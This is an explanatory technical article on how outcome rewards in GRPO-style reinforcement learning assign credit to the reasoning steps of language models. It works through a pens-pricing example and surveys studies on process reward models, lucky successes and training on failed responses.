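# Partial credit for failed reasoning and the risk of reinforcing lucky steps

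## Which steps of a wrong answer deserve credit?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions brought about a result. For a language model solving a hard problem, the actions are the reasoning steps it writes before giving an answer. Developers improve this reasoning with reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt problems, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Often the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, even though a wrong answer can follow mostly sound steps and a right one can follow a serious mistake.

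Long responses make the problem worse. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers (Zhang, 2026). A single mark for a response that long gives very little information about where the reasoning went wrong.

A *response* here means one complete attempt at a problem, made of reasoning steps and a final answer. Research papers also call this a rollout or a trajectory.

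### How a model learns from its own responses

In each round of training, the model writes a group of responses to a problem. The responses differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed for the possible next tokens. Each response then receives a numerical reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not.

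The training program next converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a response or step did than a baseline. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the sign of the advantage matters most, because the model's parameters are updated to make the sampled text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The size of the advantage scales the update.

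A popular way of computing advantages for reasoning tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. It uses the other responses to the same problem as the baseline. For response *i* in a group of *G* responses with rewards *r*, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

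where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Every token in the response receives this same number. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, on about 144,000 questions. They also put two brakes on the update: a limit on how much a token gains or loses from moving far in one round, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Their rewards came from a trained scoring model. DeepSeek-R1 later used GRPO with a plain check of whether the answer was correct, and that is the version to keep in mind for the example below.

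### One problem and four responses

Three pens cost 2 pounds. What do 12 pens cost with 25% off? Twelve pens make four lots of three, which cost 8 pounds, and the discount brings that down to 6. Suppose a model writes these four responses:

| Response | Steps | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 / 3 = 4, then 4 × 2 = 8, then 8 × 0.75 = 6 | 6 pounds | 1 | +1 |
| B | 12 / 3 = 4, then 4 × 2 = 8, then 8 − 0.25 = 7.75 | 7.75 pounds | 0 | −1 |
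| C | 12 / 2 = 6 | 6 pounds | 1 | +1 |
| D | 12 × 3 = 36, then 36 × 2 = 72, then 72 × 0.75 = 54 | 54 pounds | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct response gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1.

Response B goes wrong only at the end, where it takes off 25 pence instead of 25 per cent. Its first two steps are the same as response A's, but they receive −1 along with the error. Response C divides the number of pens by a price in pounds, which is meaningless in this problem, and ignores the discount. It gets 6 by coincidence, so the division receives +1. The original form of GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in C is reinforced more strongly than each token in the longer response A.

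In this group, A's +1 roughly offsets B's −1 on the opening they share, but nothing offsets the reward for C's division. The size of a response's reward or penalty also depends on how the other responses in the group scored. If C had failed too, leaving A as the only success, A would have received about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

A failed response's *good prefix* consists of the steps before its first error. B's good prefix has two steps. C is a *lucky success*, a response that reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning. Its division is a *lucky step*, an invalid or unsupported step that gains credit because a correct answer happened to follow.

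Models reach correct answers through invalid reasoning often enough to matter, at least on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a figure from ProcessBench that 51.8% of solutions with correct answers to olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems contained invalid reasoning. ProcessBench is a collection of model solutions in which people have located the errors.

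### What "a good step" can mean

Judged by validity, B's opening clearly seems to deserve more credit than it gets, and C's division less. But validity is only one standard, and much of the difference in how training methods assign credit comes from their using different standards. A step can be good because it is valid, because it makes progress, because the model's answer depends on it, or because it reads plausibly. These properties often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them.

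A *valid* step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier split this into "groundedness", for agreement with the facts in the question, and "validity", for the inference itself. They treat coherence separately. A step is coherent if its preconditions have already been stated. If response A had skipped from 12 / 3 = 4 to 8 × 0.75 = 6, a reader might wonder where the 8 came from, but a short calculation would still justify it.

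This standard is awkward to apply to Response D. The first step is invalid because nothing in the problem supports multiplying 12 pens by 3, even though the arithmetic is correct. The last step applies a 25% discount to a price of 72 pounds and gets 54, which follows from the step before. Whether the last step counts as good depends on whether one judges the inference alone or the whole chain up to that point.

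*Progress* is the amount by which a step raises the chance of a correct final answer, whether or not the step is valid. Suppose the model solves the pens problem 50% of the time before writing any steps, and 80% of the time once it has written 4 × 2 = 8. The two opening steps have together made 30 percentage points of progress. In C, once the model has written 12 / 2 = 6, it will almost certainly answer 6 pounds, so its chance of success rises from 50% to nearly 100%. On these illustrative figures, the meaningless division makes more progress than the two valid steps combined. D's last step, the discount calculation, is valid but makes almost no progress, because the response had already lost nearly all its chance of success.

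Progress also depends on which model continues the response. If a stronger model already solves the pens problem 99% of the time, writing 12 / 3 = 4 barely raises its chance of success, although the step is just as valid.

Reading the text can't establish whether the answer *depends* on a step, because that is a question about cause and effect inside the model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. In response A, one could replace the 8 with a 10 and let the model continue. If the model is using its written steps, it should now answer 7.50. If it still answers 6, the written calculation is weak evidence of how the model got there, and researchers call such text unfaithful reasoning. A step can also be wrong even when the answer depends on it. The answer in C may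 depend entirely on the bad division, in which case the text is faithful even though the reasoning is wrong.

A *plausible* step looks right to whoever or whatever is judging it. B's last step could be plausible because the subtraction is correct, it comes where a discount should, and 0.25 seems to belong in a problem about 25%. A hurried marker or a trained scorer could accept it. An invalid step that a scorer mistakenly rates as valid is an *overcredited step*. Lucky steps and overcredited steps both teach the model something false. C's division gets credit from the final answer, even if no one checks the step, while B's subtraction could get credit only from a scorer that misjudged it.

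Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks of validity where possible, such as recomputing arithmetic or running a proof checker. They treat a judge working from a rubric as a fallback that provides weaker evidence. Zhang makes a related complaint about the research literature, warning against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into a single undefined quantity called "credit". The complaint seems fair, since on the pens problem the choice of standard determines whether C's division should become more or less likely.

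### Outcome rewards, process reward models and critics

An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It applies none of the four standards to individual steps, and under GRPO every step is rewarded or penalized according to the answer. It is attractive because a short program can compute it wherever the answer is a number or string that can be compared with a reference. The term is easily confused with "outcome reward model", which is a trained model. Lambert describes this model as estimating, at every token, whether the response will turn out correct, after training on examples in which each token carried the label of the whole response. It can therefore score parts of a response differently, which a plain check of the answer cannot do.

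A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score each reasoning step, given the problem and the steps before it. It learns from step labels supplied by people or automatic procedures. Shao and colleagues described a version of GRPO that uses these scores. It normalises each step's score against all the step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the response.

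In the pens problem, suppose a PRM gives 1 to every step before the first error and 0 from the error onwards. The four responses contain ten steps, counting C's as one, and five of them score 1. Normalising turns the ones into +1 and the zeros into −1. Summing from each step to the end then gives A's steps advantages of +3, +2 and +1, B's +1, 0 and −1, C's single step −1, and D's −3, −2 and −1. C's lucky step is no longer rewarded, and B's two valid steps are no longer punished. However, B's second step still gets no credit, because its sum includes the later error. These results assume that the PRM makes no mistakes. If it gives B's faulty subtraction a 1, B earns the same advantages as A.

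A *critic*, or value function, is a learned function that estimates the chance that a partial response will end in a correct answer. Lambert defines it more generally as estimating expected future reward, which is the same when a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The critic learns from the model's own responses during training, so its estimates must change as the model does. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds, uses a critic as its baseline. Shao and colleagues dropped the critic partly because it is usually about as large as the model being trained, and because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to learn accurate estimates for earlier tokens.

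The change in a critic's estimate from one step to the next measures progress. With the figures used above, B's opening would receive +0.3 and its false discount about −0.8, which is close to what most people would want. Even an accurate critic would give C's division about +0.5, although the step is invalid, because it made a correct answer more likely.

In practice, PRMs and critics overlap. Lee and Hockenmaier note that developers train some PRMs on correctness labels and others on estimates of how often a step leads to the right answer. The second kind is closer to a critic in what it measures.

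### Where the comparison comes from

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they described as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems similar to the one about pens. For process feedback, they trained the model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. For outcome feedback, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it to imitate those with correct answers, and repeated the cycle. This procedure discards failed responses without penalizing them, so it would have wasted response B and trained the model to imitate response C.

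Process and outcome feedback produced similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% and 23.5% respectively, even though outcome feedback needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But among solutions with correct answers, human annotators found at least one incorrect step in 11.4% of those from the process-trained model and 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained one.

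These figures are noisy. The first ranges from 4.8% to 18.0% and the second from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both annotators had to object or only one. The two models also differed in their training text as well as their feedback, since one learned from human-written text and the other from text it had generated. The study is therefore consistent with the worry about lucky steps, but it doesn't show that the feedback caused the difference.

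In one of its examples of an incorrect step, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out six masks a day and finished with the right answer of 12, but in between it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", which makes no sense. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, and they cautioned that written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

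Uesato and colleagues' results blur the contrast between the two kinds of feedback. An outcome reward model, trained only on whether answers were correct, agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time but with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Using that model's scores for reinforcement learning, instead of just checking the final answer, cut the rate of flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspected that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than working out the answer, and warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning more often leads to a good result.

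Their instructions to annotators also mixed two of the standards described above. They defined a "major mistake" as a step that expressed incorrect information, which concerns validity, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution, which is closer to progress.

The following year, Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, extended the comparison to MATH, a harder set of competition problems. OpenAI's labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. The neutral label could cover a valid but poor suggestion, which left some room for a step to be sound without being useful. When used to choose the best of many finished solutions, a PRM trained on these labels picked a correct one for 78.2% of a subset of the test problems, more than a reward model trained on outcomes. Lightman and colleagues did not use the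 PRM's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result leaves open what happens when a model learns from step scores. They did look for overcredited steps by sending their labellers wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM had rated highly.

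## What does an outcome reward do to good steps in a failed response?

In the pens example, A and B share their two opening steps, so A's +1 and B's −1 cancel there. B's false discount appears in no other response, so its −1 remains, as does the +1 on A's correct discount. The outcome reward therefore penalizes roughly the right step, even though nobody checked the steps individually.

That result depends on A. If the model had written only B, C and D, nothing would have offset the penalty on B's opening. Two valid steps would have become less likely, and C's lucky division would have become more likely.

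*DaGRPO* (2025) treats the cancellation as a defect, which it calls "gradient conflict". Models tend to reuse the same reasoning patterns, so right and wrong responses share a lot of text, and the opposing updates leave the probability of that text almost unchanged. The same cancellation can also be seen more favourably.

### Shared openings have an implicit score

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training with a step scorer, even though nobody has built one. Take a set *S* of responses in the group *G* that begin with the same tokens. The implicit reward for the shared text is the average reward of the responses in *S*, and its advantage is

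$$\hat{A}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(r_S) - \mathrm{mean}(r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_G)}$$

The proof is short. If several responses are identical up to and including some token, an update to that token changes the model in the same way whichever response it comes from. Replacing each response's own advantage with the average for the set therefore leaves the total update unchanged. If every number and symbol in the pens example is one token, the implicit scores are:

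| Text | Responses that share it | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A, B, C, D | 0.5 | 0 |
| / | A, B, C | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| 3 = 4, then 4 × 2 = 8, then 8 | A, B | 0.5 | 0 |
| × 0.75 = 6 | A | 1 | +1 |
| − 0.25 = 7.75 | B | 0 | −1 |
| 2 = 6 | C | 1 | +1 |
| × 3 = 36, and the rest of D | D | 0 | −1 |

The scores estimate progress because they measure how often a correct answer followed, but they don't measure whether a step is valid. C's division still gets +1, and its lucky answer contributes to the credit for the division sign it shares with A and B.

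The theorem assumes that the training program averages the update over all tokens in the group, whereas the original GRPO averages within each response first. It also assumes only one update per batch of responses, so the limit on how far a token's probability can move never takes effect. Sullivan and Koller note that common training software already averages over all tokens in the group. Under the original averaging, A and B would still nearly cancel because they are about the same length.

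*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO assigns credit between responses but not within them. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, with very large groups, the expected update matches that of a method that credits each token for how much it changed the chance of success. Both results are correct because every step in a single response gets the same credit, and differences between steps emerge only when many responses are added up.

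### The flaw in the implicit score

A shared opening counts once for every response that contains it. Sullivan and Koller point out that if a common opening has a positive advantage, the multiplied reward can crowd out alternatives that the model has barely tried, and that if the advantage is negative, the multiplied penalty can make a successful response less likely.

Suppose the model writes B twice, giving five responses of which A and C are correct. The group's average reward is 0.4, but the three responses with the valid opening average 0.33 because only one of them succeeds. The opening's advantage is about −0.14, and it applies three times. The valid steps are penalized because C reached the correct answer by luck. If C had failed, the group average would have been 0.2 and the same opening would have earned a positive advantage.

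Sullivan and Koller's fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of responses that share that token. The opening in this example would then lose 0.14 once instead of three times. They acknowledge that the method only lessens this half of the problem.

λ-GRPO beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across five mathematics benchmarks. The comparisons used two small models, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained with and without the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Qwen's average score rose from 48.4% to 55.8% without the penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with it. Llama's rose 1.6 points in one setting and fell 0.2 in the other. The models also reached their best validation accuracy in less than half as many training steps with λ-GRPO. The gains look real for Qwen, but some of the benchmarks are so small that an increase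 from 30% to 40% on AIME 2024 means three more problems solved.

### When averaging fails

The implicit score helps only where responses share text. Sullivan and Koller found some sharing in 99.8% of 6,700 groups of six responses, but a group counts even if only two of its responses start with the same word. The length of the shared text is a better guide. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that responses to a set of programming problems diverged within 10 to 20 tokens, out of about 400. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a checked answer.) On those figures, at most 5% of a response belongs to a shared opening. For responses of 23,000 tokens, like DeepSeek-R1's on AIME, the share is probably much smaller.

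Once a response has diverged from the others, every later token receives the reward of the whole response. The averaging in the theorem also requires an exact match, so it doesn't connect "12 / 3 = 4" with "twelve pens make four lots of three", even though they express the same valid step. Sullivan and Koller found that the shared portion grew during training as accuracy levelled off, but by then the model was producing less varied responses, so there were fewer alternatives to compare.

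Even when responses share an opening, its average score is noisy if there are only a few of them. Suppose, as before, that the model succeeds 80% of the time after the valid opening. With two responses, the opening's score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and there is a 36% chance that at least one response fails. With 64 responses, the score would usually fall within about 5 percentage points of 80%.

### Groups in which every answer is wrong

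If every response in a group fails, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The good prefixes in that group earn neither credit nor blame. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, a group of *G* responses is uniformly right or uniformly wrong with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups.

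This happens often on hard problems. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got no reward at all on 41.7% of MATH competition problems before training and 39.3% after one pass through the data. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the shares were 79.2% and 77.5%. On these problems, only the drift penalty still acts, pulling the model back towards its reference copy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this with 190 problems that a model had got either right every time or wrong every time in 512 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that a larger share of all-wrong problems was associated with lower performance, though weaker models would fail more problems anyway.

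*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward. Some methods replace these groups with fresh ones, and others predict which problems will produce uniform groups and skip those problems. This saves computation but leaves the failed responses unused. Another approach calculates advantages from how uncertain the model was at each token. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the start of a reference solution and lengthens it until the success rate reaches a target, since the signal is strongest when half the attempts succeed.

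Clever methods can only recover so much. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several on a simple graph-search task that the starting model never solved. All of them failed, including some designed for this situation. One succeeded on an easier version, on which the starting model failed less often.

Groups in which every response is wrong probably contain useful reasoning that GRPO does not use. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 responses, all with wrong final answers. That model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on AIME 2024, and scored 5% to 10% below a model that imitated correct responses to the same problems. The wrong responses often included self-checks and alternative approaches, so some of the benefit may have come from learning these habits. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026)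 proposes directly rewarding the good steps at the start of a response.

### Training on failures alone

Even if imitating wrong responses helps, penalizing them can work almost as well as full training, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They sampled eight responses to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and split the reward into its positive and negative parts. One version of the model learned only from correct responses, each worth +1, and another learned only from wrong ones, each worth −1. The researchers switched off normalization, so unlike in GRPO, a group of eight failures still produced an update.

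These results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in the given number of attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
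| Both, with correct ones weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training with penalties alone brought MATH accuracy within a point of GRPO's and kept the variety that lets a model solve more problems when it has many attempts. Training with rewards alone removed much of that variety. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less impressive than they look, because each problem accounts for 3.3 points.

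Zhu and colleagues explain the result by tracking each token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Penalizing a token with probability π lowers its logit in proportion to π(1 − π) and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose that after writing 8 in the pens problem, the model gives the multiplication sign a probability of 50%, the minus sign 40% and the plus sign 10%. Penalizing the minus sign lowers its logit by 0.24 units and raises the multiplication sign's by 0.20 and the plus sign's by 0.04. Most of the increase goes to the multiplication sign, which is correct, because the model had already given it a higher probability than the plus sign.

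Under this formula, a penalty barely affects routine good steps. A valid token with 99% probability loses only about 0.01 units, while one with 50% probability loses 0.25, the maximum. A good prefix made of familiar arithmetic should therefore survive in a failed response, but a sound, less habitual step could be weakened substantially.

Zhu and colleagues report limits to training on failures. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, and they worked mainly with Qwen models, which already reason well about mathematics. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested training on wrong responses alone on three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both correct and wrong responses, when each model had 32 attempts. It damaged the reasoning of a model distilled from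 DeepSeek-R1, and it led Qwen3-8B-Base to produce garbled characters. Penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens, and some of it eventually lands on irrelevant ones. Training on correct responses alone also failed on Qwen3-8B-Base, which learned to guess answers without reasoning. The evidence favours using both correct and wrong responses, with negative-only training as a special case that works when the model's second choices are already good.

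### Penalties can also make correct responses less likely

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues measured how a single GRPO update changed the probability of correct responses. They sampled eight responses per question, kept the groups with both right and wrong answers, and reset the model after each update. On some questions the correct responses barely became more likely, and on others they became less likely. When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong responses, the gains were often several times larger.

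The smallest gains tended to come from questions where a wrong response was nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong response listed the primes correctly and explained which ones to keep, then left out 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized the whole response. Deng and colleagues' analysis shows that this penalty harms correct responses most when the model represents them and the wrong response similarly internally. The wording doesn't have to match exactly, so the penalty affects good steps that the averaging in Sullivan and Koller's theorem cannot protect.

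This is compatible with the success of negative-only training, because a specific correct response can lose probability while others gain it. Zhu and colleagues measured whether the trained model could reach right answers by any route, while Deng and colleagues tracked the probability of particular correct responses, word for word. Penalizing B helps A by making the false discount less likely, but also hurts it by making the opening that A needs less likely. The net effect depends on how much of the wrong response was sound and how likely the model already was to produce a correct alternative.

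Deng and colleagues' accuracy figures support keeping some penalties. Removing all penalties lowered one model's average score on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Removing or reducing only the penalties on tokens that most harmed correct responses raised it to 41.9%. Across the models and training sets they tried, this selective approach scored 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than GRPO.

The damage can be much worse when a model uses tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine. By step 140, about 60% of its wrong responses began with a good search, meaning one that retrieved the same documents as a search in a correct response. The probability of those opening searches still fell, and it fell faster than the probability of the next action. Between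 steps 120 and 140, a single update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions sampled. The model then began to write nonsense, and training collapsed. Rewards kept rising during the early part of the decline, so someone watching only the rewards would have missed it.

### Correct actions that the model rarely tries

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied outcome rewards in a puzzle simple enough to calculate the best action exactly. A locked chest blocks the way out of a room, with a key and a hammer beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. A failed key looks the same either way, so the player must infer which situation it is in. After *k* failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

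$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

This gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The hammer is the better choice above 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer. Switching is a good decision at that point but still fails 43% of the time, which makes the game a useful test of whether outcome rewards can credit good decisions that often fail.

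The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a player who switched tools with these probabilities. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO then changed these figures to 10% and 77%, both closer to the best policy. On new problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting models and perfect play. With enough attempts, averaging over outcomes rewarded a good decision even though it often failed.

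The result reversed when the starting models rarely switched. In one set of experiments, the hammer appeared in at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the training games, and the models did not learn to use it in any of the 90 reinforcement learning runs. Training also cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the models kept earning rewards with the key and almost never tried the hammer.

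Whether a run learned the switch depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning it, and about 80 gave it a 90% chance. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, so it shouldn't be applied to ordinary language models. The mechanism probably does apply to them, since it follows from how GRPO treats groups without a success.

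It also complicates the case for large groups. Larger groups give better averages for shared openings, but with a fixed number of attempts, there are fewer groups to learn from. In one comparison with 102,400 attempts per run, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

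## Does rewarding right answers favour valid reasoning or luck?

In the locked-chest game, averaging over many attempts rewarded a good decision that often failed. It might also penalize bad reasoning that occasionally succeeds. If that kind of reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, the penalties for its failures should outweigh the credit for a lucky success.

### The case that valid reasoning wins

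Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this argument into a theorem about GRPO. They sort responses into two kinds. A response counts as valid if its whole chain of reasoning is accurate and complete, and as invalid otherwise. Suppose that a share *p* of the responses to a problem is valid, that valid responses reach the right answer with probability α, and that invalid ones do so with probability β. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is

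$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

and the standard deviation σ is the square root of μ(1 − μ). In a large group, the average advantages of valid and invalid responses approach

$$\frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

Whenever α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes valid reasoning more likely. The theorem assumes that valid reasoning succeeds more often than invalid reasoning, that the group is large enough for stable averages, and that the group contains both right and wrong answers.

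Suppose 30% of responses are valid. Valid responses succeed 90% of the time and invalid ones 20%. The mean reward is then 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is about 0.49.

| Reasoning | Answer | Share of responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Right | 27% | +1.20 |
| Valid | Wrong | 3% | −0.83 |
| Invalid | Right | 14% | +1.20 |
| Invalid | Wrong | 56% | −0.83 |

Valid responses average about +1.00 and invalid ones about −0.43, as the theorem predicts. But a lucky success gets +1.20, the same as a sound solution, and lucky successes make up about a third of the rewarded responses. Invalid reasoning becomes less likely only because its failures outnumber its successes by four to one.

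### Counting only right answers with sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about whether this kind of training improves reasoning at all. Researchers often measure Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts at a problem gives the right answer. With hundreds of attempts, models without this training often match or overtake trained ones, as in Zhu and colleagues' MATH results. Some researchers concluded from this that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

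Wen and colleagues objected that many of the untrained model's extra successes might be lucky. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is correct as well. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) If *D* of *G* sampled responses pass both tests, the measure for that problem is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \bigg/ \binom{G}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that *K* responses drawn from the *G* all fail.

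On ordinary Pass@K, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a version trained by DAPO, as usual. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value of *K* up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because the competition took place after the model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

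One of the untrained model's lucky successes was on an AIME problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed the rhombus was a square, which the problem doesn't say, and still reached the correct answer of 480.

All of these results depend on a model's judgements. Checking so many long solutions by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 check each response three times. They reported separate results for responses that passed at least one check, a majority of checks and all three. They also examined some of the hardest cases themselves.

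Large values of *K* make the measure sensitive to small error rates in the judge. Suppose the untrained model gets a problem right by luck in 50 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each lucky success. The judge then has a 92% chance of accepting at least one of them, which gives the model credit for the problem. Requiring the judge to accept the same attempt three times would cut this to under 1% if its errors were independent, but it probably repeats some of its mistakes when asked the same question again.

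False acceptances would mostly help the untrained model, so they can't easily explain the gap. False rejections are a greater concern because the judge is told to treat missing steps as errors, and could fail the untrained model's solutions if they were sound but skipped steps. The result is good evidence that training improved the written solutions, but weaker evidence of how much of the improvement was in the reasoning.

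### Sound and lucky successes can grow together

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training run and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps and kept rising. But even when the model was answering nearly all the easier training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. Using a 32-billion-parameter judge, they found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct responses from three models. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy rose, but the share of correct responses with unreliable reasoning stayed at about 30%. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the difference.

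A constant share of lucky successes among right answers is consistent with the theorem. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% and 30% of right answers remain lucky, sound successes rise from 28% to 49% of all responses and lucky ones from 12% to 21%. Both increase as failures decrease, so a developer could truthfully report that valid reasoning had become more common even though lucky successes had too.

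The pattern can be worse for models that reason about images as well as text. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), outcome training raised average accuracy on five benchmarks, but not the proportion of responses with both a right answer and reasoning that supported it. Right answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more frequent. A reward that ranked the correct responses to each problem against one another raised the proportion with both a right answer and supporting reasoning to 54.7%, compared with 47.4% for outcome rewards alone.

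*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes a way to test a model's reasoning without a judge to evaluate it. The researchers kept the first 90% of the thinking in a correct response and had the model write the rest again. If the reasoning had nearly established the answer, the new ending should usually be right too. For short correct responses, the new ending was often wrong. This suggests that the model had originally guessed from inconclusive reasoning, a guess that even a perfect answer checker would reward.

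### Shortcuts that beat the average

The theorem puts all invalid reasoning into one category with one success rate. But a model has many ways of reasoning badly, and some work much better than others. Split the invalid responses in the earlier example into two habits:

| Habit | Share of responses | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 30% | 90% | +1.00 |
| Invalid shortcut | 10% | 60% | +0.39 |
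| Other invalid reasoning | 60% | 13% | −0.56 |

The mean reward is still 0.41 and invalid reasoning as a whole still succeeds 20% of the time, so the theorem applies, but the shortcut has a positive advantage. If each habit's share changes in line with its average advantage, a habit's share grows whenever its success rate is above the current mean, whether or not the habit is valid. The shortcut's share therefore keeps growing until the mean passes 0.6, and only then does valid reasoning start to displace it.

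How much this matters depends on how common valid reasoning is at the start. In the example, the shortcut peaks at about 11.5% of responses, barely above where it began. If valid reasoning starts at 1% instead of 30%, with the difference going to the other invalid responses, the shortcut peaks at about 47%. These figures assume very large groups; with groups of ordinary size, the model might never sample the valid approach before the shortcut takes over, much as it never tried the hammer in the chest game. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) analyses an idealized version of this problem, in which the model settles on a wrong way of answering before it samples any of the rare correct responses.

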